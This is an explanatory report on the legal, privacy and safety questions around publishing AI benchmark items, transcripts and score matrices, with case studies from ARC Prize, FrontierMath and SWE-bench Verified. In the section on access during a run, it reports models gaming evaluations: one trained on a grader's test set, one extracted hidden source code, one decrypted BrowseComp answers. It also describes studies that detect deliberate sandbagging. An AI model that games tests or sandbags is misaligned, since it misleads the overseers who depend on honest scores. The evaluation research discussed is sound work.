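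Copyright may not protect a model's output, even if the tester owns it. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright covers only what a human author contributes, and that writing a prompt does not normally give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. A tester may therefore be free to publish a response but unable to stop others from copying it.

The developer also can't waive other people's rights. On safety benchmarks that request copyrighted text, this makes the records of a model's failures the riskiest to publish. If a model complied with one of HarmBench's requests for song lyrics, the record would contain the lyrics. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright when ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics. That first-instance ruling concerned a developer, but a tester who published such responses would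 also be distributing the lyrics.

In these terms, OpenAI prohibited customers from using output to develop competing models, Anthropic prohibited them from using its service to build competing products or train competing models, and Google had a similar rule for its API. Anyone can download a public archive and train a model on the responses, including a rival developer who has not agreed to the terms. Publishing responses is not itself training a model, and it is unsettled whether a tester breaches the contract by releasing them under a licence that permits others to train on them. A tester that also builds models has more reason to worry than a university that doesn't.

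In 2025, the general service terms of Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud allowed customers to publish benchmark results only if they included all the information needed to replicate the test. The terms also required customers to let the provider test the customers' products. The replication requirement promotes openness, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who tests a model on held-out items through one of these services, because a full replication would need those items.

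Companies revise these terms often, and the terms that matter are those in force when the test took place or when the tester published. Testers should save a dated copy of the terms with the records. Otherwise, someone who wants to release a response matrix years later will have to reconstruct what each developer allowed at the time.

### Reasoning traces

A tester often can't publish a model's full reasoning because the developer never supplied it. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It also warned some users who tried to extract the hidden text. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, also returned summaries by default. A field labelled "reasoning" in an item-level record may therefore contain a summary instead of the reasoning itself.

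ARC Prize describes the reasoning that its Provider Adapter harness preserves as opaque, so testers can't read or publish that either.

Outsiders can still do useful work with the traces they receive. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* analyses 160 replays and reasoning traces from an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. ARC Prize released its analysis package as open-source software and linked to replays of the public games, but the scores came from the semi-private games.

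### ARC Prize and Claude Fable 5

A contract can also prevent a result from being produced. To test a closed model, ARC Prize must send its semi-private tasks to the developer's servers. It therefore requires zero data retention from every provider, meaning the provider does not store prompts or responses after processing them. ARC Prize also signs confidentiality agreements where they apply and switches off web search, which could leak tasks. It acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

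On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that was incompatible with this policy. For its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for 30 days on every platform. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and a system that doesn't store the prompts can't detect the pattern.

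*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 under this rule. ARC Prize offered to post the results if it could test the model without handing over its questions.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Storing conversations does not mean training on them, and Anthropic says its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read them, for example after an automated system has flagged one, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. But flagged conversations can stay on the servers for longer than 30 days, and ARC Prize would have no direct way to confirm that Anthropic had deleted the rest. If the tasks did leak, ARC Prize would have to replace them, and scores on the new tasks would no longer be directly comparable with earlier models' scores. Anthropic's reason for the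 rule, searching for misuse, also applies only weakly to a known organisation that sends it abstract puzzles, so exempting a few named testers would have done little to weaken that search.

ARC Prize later obtained scores for Fable 5. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these models from Anthropic, in a version that includes releases up to 20 November 2026:

| Model | Covered Model? | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
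|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | Yes | 98.5% | 89.2% | no score |
| Opus 5 (July) | No | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Yes | 97.5% | 90.0% | no score |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | No | 98.5% | 93.3% | no score |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | Yes | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

The missing ARC-AGI-3 scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 don't prove that the dispute continued. Opus 5.5 has no score either, even though the retention rule doesn't apply to it. Scores can also be missing because there was too little time for testing. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 was tested on ARC-AGI-3 at only one of its two effort settings because the testing window was short.

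Neither organisation has published an explanation of how the Fable models came to be tested. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a minimum retention period of 30 days by default. It offered eligible customers zero retention for a limited time, but only for their own internal business applications, a description that fits a public benchmark poorly. Anthropic was also introducing a system that can keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. ARC Prize's policy still requires zero retention from every provider, so the two organisations probably reached some arrangement.

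Under zero retention, the tester keeps the only copy of the responses to the hidden tasks, so the developer can't use its own logs to confirm or dispute a result later.

### FrontierMath and the owner who is also a contestant

OpenAI commissioned the first 300 FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI and owns them. Epoch AI set out the terms in January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3's score of 25%. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was preparing to hold out. Epoch AI could test models on the benchmark and publish the scores.

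Under this arrangement, Epoch AI can't decide on its own to publish the commissioned problems, even if it concludes that contamination no longer matters. OpenAI, whose models compete on the benchmark, could also study problems that its rivals could not see. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but the agreement was verbal. An outsider can't check whether a company kept such a promise, and honest staff could still learn from the problems what kind of mathematics to work on. The held-out set is a better safeguard because it depends less on the promise. If OpenAI's models did much worse on that set than on similarly difficult problems whose solutions OpenAI had, that would be evidence that access had inflated their scores.

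Epoch AI's contract also prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying for the work. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Who owned the benchmark mattered more to readers of the o3 score than most of the settings in a typical record.

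### Personal data in prompts and transcripts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable living person, which benchmarks made from real conversations can easily include. WildBench draws on chats that users agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. A user's consent doesn't cover other people whose information appears in the chat, such as a colleague whose email the user pasted in.

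Tests built from student data raise the same issue. AIMS lists several, including one based on 513 anonymised homework samples about electrical circuits and another with students' practice and exam grades from a study of mathematics tutoring. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The comments can also be the examiner's personal data, and the same reasoning could cover human graders' remarks in an item-level record.

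Agents can add personal data to the evaluation records that the benchmark's owner never selected. An agent repairing software may print the project's history, which contains contributors' names and email addresses. These are still personal data under the GDPR even though they were already public, and anyone who republishes them needs a lawful basis. An agent with access to an inbox or the open web can collect far more sensitive material. A tester therefore has to check what the tools returned as well as the original items.

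An unusual medical history can identify a patient even after names are removed. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that data in which codes replace identities may be personal data for one holder but not for another, depending on whether that holder can work out who the people are. The ruling helps a tester who shares records with a single university under an agreement. It helps less with publication, because the tester can't know what other information future readers will have.

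Permanent archives can also conflict with the GDPR, which gives people a right to have their data erased unless erasure would seriously impair research. Every Eval Ever keeps old entries permanently, so it would need a way to remove a stranger's phone number if an entry contained one. Storing the text separately from the scores makes this easier, because the archive could delete the text and leave the response matrix intact.

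In the United States, the rules depend more on the kind of record and who holds it. Separate federal laws cover health records held by hospitals and insurers and student records held by schools. A tester who obtained the same text from a public forum might fall under neither.

### Confidentiality before a model's release

Developers often give outside testers access to a model before launch, and the testers usually sign a confidentiality agreement first. The transcripts show how the unreleased model behaves and may include the tester's held-out items, so either party can have grounds to block publication even if the other would agree.

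Some agreements give the developer control over the report as well as the transcripts. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition, but readers could not see what, if anything, the review had changed.

ARC Prize promises to publish results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's public release, and says that sponsors can't extend this period or have results edited. The deadline protects the developer's launch plans and prevents it from suppressing a bad score for a released model. But because the 30 days begin at public release, the policy sets no publication date for a model that is tested and then cancelled. Evaluators could fix this by adding a final publication date to the contract, such as six months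 after the test, that applies whether or not the model has been released.

Confidentiality terms should cover the different parts of a record separately. A developer may have a good reason to protect a new model's reasoning traces for years, but much less reason to protect a list of correct and incorrect answers after launch. If the contract makes "all test results" confidential, the tester needs permission to release either.

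### Can testers release the scores when they can't release the text?

In the United States, copyright is unlikely to prevent the release of item-level results. The Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that facts can't be copyrighted, however much work it took to collect them, and whether a model got item 212 right is a fact. The usual layout of a response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each item, is too obvious to be original. A tester who can't publish GPQA's questions can therefore still publish which models got each one right.

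It is less clear whether copyright covers scores that depend on human judgement. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), an appeals court held that a company's estimates of coin prices were original enough for copyright because they reflected its staff's expertise. An expert's grade for an essay might qualify for the same reason, although other courts have been sceptical of copyright in single numbers. The argument is weaker for a judge model's grade, because it has no human author.

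In the EU, the database right could apply to a whole response matrix. It lasts 15 years and lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part. But the Court of Justice ruled in *British Horseracing Board* (2004) that the right protects investment only in obtaining, checking or presenting existing data, not in creating new data. It is debatable whether a tester who runs a model creates the scores or obtains them. If the tester creates them, the cost of the run does not count towards protection. An archive that collects and checks other people's scores has a better claim. The right belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, so an American laboratory would not have it.

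Contracts are the more serious obstacle. A confidentiality agreement can cover scores as well as transcripts, and although no one can legally own facts, a tester who has promised to keep them secret is normally still bound by that promise. What a tester may release then depends on the wording of the agreement, which testers can influence most before they run the test. They can ask for the right to publish item scores on a fixed date even if the items and responses stay private.

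## When is it safer to withhold items and transcripts?

Publishing a complete record can do harm even when the tester has the right to publish it. The items may contaminate the training data of later models. A question about virology, or a model's good answer to it, may help someone cause an outbreak. A developer or a model may also learn from the record how to score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to test. These risks come from different parts of the record and fade at different speeds, so testers should weigh each one separately.

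### How test items reach training data

Developers train language models largely on text copied from the web, where a benchmark's items can appear on pages other than its own. Researchers quote items in papers, and users discuss them in forums. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that large benchmarks include smaller ones, which makes the origin of an item harder to trace. Some items were public before anyone put them in a benchmark, such as the bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench, which are also in the public histories of the projects they came from. Testing can also leak items if a developer stores the prompts it receives and later trains on them.

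The reference answer is the most damaging part to publish, and deleting that field doesn't always hide it. If a record shows that a model chose option C and scored 1, the answer is C. A successful agent's transcript contains a whole worked solution. A score alone, such as a record that a model got item 212 right, carries almost no risk of contamination because it gives other models nothing to memorise.

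Benchmark owners often add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to their files. A developer who wants to keep the benchmark out of its training data can search for the code and delete every document that contains it. Outsiders can also test whether a model can complete the code from its first few digits. A code of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that can do this was almost certainly trained on it.

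The canary protects only the text it accompanies. People who paste a question into a forum or translate it rarely copy the code, and the original bug fixes behind SWE-bench never had one. An archive of item-level records should put the code in every record, because developers may split a file into pieces before filtering it. Testing whether a model knows the code can also mislead outsiders. The model may have learned the items from copies without the code, or it may know the code only from an article about canaries.

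In response to worries about contamination, the OpenEval researchers argue that secrecy also makes the problem harder to solve. Developers can't filter items out of their training data if they don't know what the items are, and a public archive gives them a list to search for. Outsiders can also check a developer's claim to have removed particular items by looking through the model's responses for signs that it has memorised them. The researchers acknowledge that such signs only justify further investigation, and that nobody has yet established how well the safeguards work in practice.

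This reply is convincing for benchmarks that are already online. Crawlers can find MMLU anyway, so publishing one more set of responses to it barely adds to the risk. The reply is much weaker for a held-out set, which developers can't train on while it stays private. Publication can't be undone, and afterwards outsiders would have to trust every developer to remove the items from its training data, because they can't inspect the training data of closed models.

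### Comparing public and held-out results

A model that does much better on a benchmark's public items than on its held-out ones may have trained on the public ones, or they may simply be easier. An open-weight model older than the benchmark can help to separate the two explanations. Take these invented scores:

| Model | Public items | Held-out items | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 75% | 60% | 0.69 |
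| Older reference model | 40% | 35% | 0.21 |

The public items are 0.21 logits easier for the older model, which leaves 0.48 logits of the new model's gap unexplained. Contamination could account for that remainder, or the public set may contain more of the kind of question on which new models have improved most.

Epoch AI can compare OpenAI's results on FrontierMath in a similar way. In Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI has 28 problems with their solutions and Epoch AI holds out the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the results for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives those for GPT-5.4 Pro:

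| Model and problems | Problems OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in the first row, and neither of the gaps for GPT-5.4 Pro is statistically significant. However, the problems that OpenAI has are probably harder, which could hide a modest benefit from having the solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of these 28 problems and 10 of the other 20. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Results from another developer's models on the same two sets would show how much harder OpenAI's problems are.

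### Exposure and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench and keeping 500. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, but not the tests that decide whether its fix is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It gave two reasons, each from a separate investigation.

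OpenAI looked for signs that models had seen the problems in training by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference solution and adapted its questions to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away.

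All three models reproduced exact details of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. OpenAI published examples but no count, so its results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many. OpenAI also had no access to its competitors' training data. But the problems are public, so Anthropic, Google or anyone else can repeat the questions.

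The other investigation looked for faulty problems. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. A further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
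| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In a problem from Pylint, for example, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. A model that fixes the bug but chooses another name fails. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

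The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems examined and can't be extended to the whole benchmark, since a good model is especially likely to fail faulty problems. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 problems not examined may contain more faults, including tests that accept wrong solutions.

Exposure and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix knows what the tests expect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, from the web framework Django, it recalled roughly which release introduced a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. If none of the 82 faulty problems could be solved without such knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. CAISI measured 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 in July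 2026. This doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 relied on memory. OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model may solve some of them by guessing well.

OpenAI recommends password protection for published benchmarks and strict filtering by canary strings. Neither measure would have kept Django's release notes or the original fixes out of training data. OpenAI's probe of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, found fewer and milder cases of exposure, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

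### Who found the errors in FrontierMath?

FrontierMath, whose owners kept nearly all of its problems private, also turned out to have many errors. At one point Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the benchmark. The new version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

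Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". Models scored higher across the board on the new version, but their ranking stayed similar. The old scores were therefore more misleading about how much mathematics models could do than about which model was best. The errors also make the held-out comparisons above less certain, since those used the old version and the errors may have been more common in one set than in the other.

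Epoch AI found these errors in its own benchmark, with access to every problem and solution. It had already found a few through test results. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, it found faults in two problems that the model should have been credited with solving. OpenAI could also have checked the problems whose solutions it had. Other outsiders could examine only the public problems, which now number twelve. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts how one of them still spotted a formula that made no sense in a sample problem, and the problem's author confirmed the mistake.

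The two audits can't show whether secrecy let more errors survive. The 42% covers all of FrontierMath, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%, not 59.4%. The 16.4% is a minimum, and research mathematics may be harder to check than bug fixes. Publication didn't lead to a quick correction. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI released its audit, and FrontierMath was in use for about as long before its correction.

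Publishing items matters more after an audit, because it lets readers check the findings. Anyone can open the Pylint problem and judge whether its tests are unfair, but for FrontierMath, most readers have to trust that Epoch AI's 135 corrections are right and that few errors remain.

### Biological and cyber evaluations

Questions, reference answers and transcripts can all contain hazardous information. In biology, a question may reveal which laboratory step matters, and the reference answer or a strong model's response may supply knowledge that a non-expert lacks. In cybersecurity, the most dangerous part is often the transcript, which can contain a working exploit. Nobody can learn a technique from a score alone. At most, a potential attacker could use it to choose a model, and developers already publish many such scores.

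WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge that Ai2 analysed, was published in 2024 with its multiple-choice questions. The questions cover topics related or preliminary to the most dangerous knowledge, and sensitive information was filtered out before release. Outsiders can check every published question and answer. But WMDP measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly, so someone has to show separately that a high score goes with the ability to do harm.

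The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The team did not publish the full set, to limit misuse and to keep it out of training data. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. The low expert score could mean that the questions are very hard or that some of the reference answers are wrong. The team had other experts review the questions, but outsiders can't repeat that check without the full set.

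*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from security competitions. The paper acknowledges that the work could help attackers but releases the tasks and code, arguing that defenders and policymakers need evidence they can reproduce. That is a good argument for releasing old competition puzzles, which don't involve attacks on systems in use.

Evaluations on real software need more care. In CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2025, agents tried to reproduce known flaws in open-source programs. They also found flaws that nobody had reported, which the researchers disclosed to the programs' maintainers. A harmless item can therefore lead to a hazardous transcript, so testers have to read transcripts before they publish them.

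A software flaw usually becomes less dangerous after a fix. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one. If the fix arrives in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. A tester can apply the same timetable to a transcript that reveals a software flaw. A fixed embargo makes less sense for dangerous biological knowledge because it has no equivalent of a software update.

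### Access during a run and publication afterwards

Gaming a test means getting a higher or lower score than the model's real ability would produce. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a clear case, in which the model found the test set a grader was using and trained on it. Suppose an agent has to build a forecasting program that a grader will check against last month's sales. If the agent finds those sales figures and trains the program on them, the program can score almost perfectly and still be useless for next month.

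This problem arose because the model could access the test set during the run, not because of publication. The remedy is to keep such files where the agent can't open them. The same applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which extracted hidden source code in METR's tests. Withholding the transcripts of such runs would hide the evidence that the model got its score by using material it wasn't meant to see.

During a run, an agent with web search can look up anything already published. Keeping the items private doesn't fully solve this. Epoch AI suspects that a GPT-5.4 model solved a very hard FrontierMath problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed.

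Publishing the grader's code, the hidden tests or a judge model's instructions can help developers game later runs, because they can train a model to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. Even scores can help if the owner marks as many submissions as a developer likes. If the owner of a held-out set of 500 four-option questions returns item-level scores, a developer can find every correct answer with three submissions, one answering A throughout, one B and one C. If the owner returns only totals, the developer can still find every answer in at most 1,001 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking how the total changes. The owner can prevent this by limiting attempts.

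Models might also learn from published transcripts what a test looks like, and then sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Item-level responses can help detect this. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* instructed models to sandbag and then looked for unusual patterns, such as a model failing easy items but passing much harder ones. This method detected 90% of the runs in which a model underperformed on certain categories, and 97% of those in which a trigger in the item caused the underperformance.

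Models that underperformed evenly across all items looked like weaker models. Comparing their results on 40 items with the same model's earlier record exposed 84% of these runs. Matching individual responses against earlier ones raised detection to 94–97%, and also worked when a different model had replaced the original behind an API.

The pattern check wrongly flagged 10% of honest runs. If 10 of 1,000 runs involved sandbagging on certain categories, the check would catch 9 of them and also flag 99 honest runs. The researchers also expect models trained to hide their ability to be harder to catch than models told to hide it. Testers can run these checks on private records, so the checks are a reason to keep every response, but not necessarily to publish it.

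### Conditions for withholding

Each reason justifies withholding particular parts of a record for a limited time, and each has a cost.

| Reason | What to withhold | For how long | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Items, reference answers and responses from a held-out set | Until the owner retires the set | Whether the questions, answers and tests are correct |
| Software flaws | Exploits and details of flaws that have no fix yet | Until a fix is out and users have had time to install it | Whether the exploit works and the agent found it unaided |
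| Dangerous biological knowledge | Details that would help a non-expert do harm | Indefinitely, with regular reviews | Whether the answer key and the grading are right |
| Gaming | Hidden tests, grader code and judge instructions | While the grader is in use | Whether the grader rejects good answers or accepts bad ones |

The risk of contamination is a good reason to withhold items only if they are still unexposed. PortBench may meet that condition, but a benchmark built from old public bug fixes doesn't, even if its owner guards the files carefully. The reason also weakens as a benchmark becomes too easy. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI, so by then the test had little room left to separate the best models, and there was less value in keeping it secret. Setting a retirement date in advance prevents an owner from citing contamination indefinitely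 to hide mistakes.

For hazardous content, the decision to withhold a record should depend on how much it adds to what an attacker can already find. A transcript that repeats a published solution to a competition puzzle adds little. A transcript in which a model combines scattered facts into a working method may add a lot, even if every fact was public. Someone with the right expertise has to make that judgement, preferably someone other than the model's developer, since the developer may also want to hide an embarrassing result.

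Of the reasons for withholding material, fear of gaming justifies withholding the least. Once a tester has closed a loophole or stopped using a grader, they can safely release the transcripts that exposed the fault, unless those transcripts contain held-out or hazardous material. Other testers need them because the same loophole may exist in their own harnesses.

An owner who withholds the items also becomes responsible for finding errors in them. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each problem in its audit, and Epoch AI's early estimate of the error rate was far too low. Owners of private benchmarks should therefore pay for a review before publishing the first score, and report how many items it covered and how many it changed.

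## What can be published when the full records cannot?

A benchmark owner who has good reason to withhold the items can still publish more than a total score. The table ranks eight options, roughly from most to least informative. In redacted transcripts, the tester cuts hazardous or held-out text and keeps the rest, including the score. A score matrix with opaque identifiers is a response matrix that labels the items with random codes. Paired win-loss counts show how many items two models both solved, how many neither solved and how many only one solved.

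| Release | Rescore answers | Find bad items | Run a paired test | Link to another dataset | Detect selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified access to full records | Yes, for approved users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if every run is included |
| Full release after an embargo | Yes, afterwards | Yes, afterwards | Yes, afterwards | Yes, afterwards | Only if every run is included |
| Public subset with a held-out remainder | On the subset | On the subset | On the subset | Yes | Partly, by comparing the two scores |
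| Redacted transcripts | Where the answer survives | Some | Yes | Through shared models | Omitted items only |
| Score matrix with opaque identifiers | No | Suspects only | Yes | Through shared models | Omitted items only |
| Paired win-loss counts | No | No | Yes, for the listed pairs | Roughly, through shared models | No |
| Fitted item parameters | No | Suspects only | No | Yes, if some items are public | No |
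| Totals with uncertainty | No | No | No | Roughly, through shared models | No |

The order is debatable in places. For example, an embargo eventually lets everyone check a result, but verified access lets a few people check it now. A score matrix is clearly better than the three options below it, because anyone can use it to calculate paired counts and totals, as well as item parameters if it covers enough models. Nobody can rebuild the matrix from those summaries.

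Every entry in the last column is weak because a tester can leave out whole runs. *NitiBench+* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Thai legal questions, cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. The audit found that providers had tested dozens of private variants of their models and published the best. To detect this, outsiders would have needed a list of the unpublished variants as well as complete, accurate records of the published ones.

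### Gated, encrypted and delayed releases

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* outlines terms for verified access. Researchers would register and accept rules on how they use the data, share it and report their findings. The data's owner could also check their identity or employer. Privacy and licensing restrictions would still apply. For embargoes, the paper suggests a period such as one evaluation cycle, with the schedule announced in advance.

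A few benchmarks already use weaker versions of them. Besides the promise requested of downloaders, described earlier, GPQA has a password-protected archive of its questions, with the password printed beside it. OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long web searches, comes as an encrypted file that also contains the key. These measures mainly stop web crawlers from collecting readable text by accident, and a person who wants the answers can still get them.

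Encryption of this kind may not keep out an AI agent either. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking BrowseComp, had twice guessed that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and found and decrypted the answers. An owner who needs secrecy has to store the key separately from the file and give it only to approved users.

LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions, has used delayed release. It held back the questions from its latest update, so about 30% of its questions were unpublished after the November 2024 update. Outsiders could inspect the older questions, while the newest ones offered some protection against contamination.

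It is hard to judge how much outsiders use such releases to check results, because download counts include people who only want to run the benchmark. Owners who grant verified access could publish more useful figures, such as how many researchers applied, how many got access, how long approval took and how many errors those researchers reported.

### A public subset and a held-out remainder

A public subset lets outsiders read real items and rerun them. NitiBench+ has a test set of 500 items, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law, and a separate released set of 498 chosen by the same procedure. The two sets share no questions. If a model does far better on the released set than on the test set, the benchmark's creators treat it as having trained on the released items.

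That check can detect only large effects. If every item is scored right or wrong and a model scores about 70% on both sets, the 95% margin of error for the gap is nearly 6 points. A smaller gap could easily be chance, and a larger one could still have a cause other than contamination, such as a difference in difficulty between the sets.

Related items must stay on the same side of the split. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which looks for models that can reproduce test items, gives an example from WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so she always got the "easier" or the "harder" cases. A model that has seen one sentence can write the other without having seen it. If the owner published one and held out the other, the held-out item would offer almost no protection.

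Some benchmark owners publish only sample items. *M-GATE* (2026), a private benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, releases roughly ten to twenty grammar items per language and some translation items, none of which were ever part of the live test. These samples show readers the form and difficulty of the questions. The leaderboard includes every model and configuration tested. The creators argue that readers can trust the scores without seeing the real items, because another team could build a similar set from the published procedure and because they checked the judge models against professional annotators.

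This is a good argument for trusting the method in general. But checking the judges does not show that every live item is sound, and a second team's results would apply to different items. M-GATE also doesn't replace its items over time, and it acknowledges that some exposure remains.

### What to cut from a transcript

Redaction works best when only a small part of the record is dangerous. Suppose an agent breaks into a test server after twenty failed attempts. The tester could remove the working exploit but keep the order of the commands, the number of attempts, the agent's final answer and the score. If the agent had opened a file containing the hidden tests, the tester could note that without reproducing the tests. Outsiders could then challenge the decision to count the run as a success.

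Each cut should have a label giving its length and the reason for it. Otherwise readers can't tell a short, harmless step from a long section that the tester found embarrassing. Readers still have to trust the stated reason, so a second person should approve the cuts.

An incomplete set of responses can still help predict models' scores. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) does this with stored responses, even when the models answered different questions. The method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Even if a lab publishes only the embeddings, others can sometimes reconstruct part of the text from them.

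### A score matrix, worked through

The next option removes the text altogether. Suppose an owner publishes these invented results for five models, with a random code for each item:

| Model | k7 | p2 | x9 | d4 | m1 | t6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
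| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An outsider can compare any two models item by item. For example, model A beats model C on items d4 and m1 and never loses to it, although six items are far too few for a reliable paired test. With hundreds of items and enough models, the outsider could also fit an item response theory (IRT) model to estimate how difficult each item is.

Item t6 looks wrong because only the two weakest models were marked correct on it, and its discrimination is −0.87. The answer key may say B when the correct answer is C, which would have cost the three best models the point for choosing C, or the key may be correct and the question may mislead better models. Both explanations produce the same zeros and ones, so the outsider can't tell which is right. The outsider can't correct the totals either, because a zero doesn't show which answer the model gave.

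The matrix can still help the owner find faulty items. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assume that a benchmark's total score summarises one ability. If so, models' results on each item should correlate positively with their results on the others. They flagged the items that fitted this pattern worst in nine benchmarks and had experts read them. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the experts confirmed faults in 84% of the flagged items.

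The method misses some faults. Truong and colleagues tested it on 997 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 as invalid, and no single statistic found them all. The method can also flag good items that test a different skill from the rest. Faulty grading is especially hard to confirm because a reviewer needs the model's response as well as the question and the answer key.

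Correcting a benchmark can greatly change a model's rank. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after the benchmark was revised. Owners who publish only a matrix should therefore invite outsiders to submit lists of suspect items, have experts review those items, and publish how many the experts confirmed as faulty.

### Details that give the answers away

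Publishing the option each model chose would help outsiders find errors in the answer key, but it can also reveal the key, even without any scores. If nine models each answer correctly 70% of the time, make independent mistakes and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other three options, the most popular choice is correct for about 97% of the items. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the most popular choice would be less reliable on tricky questions, but it would still recover most of an ordinary answer key.

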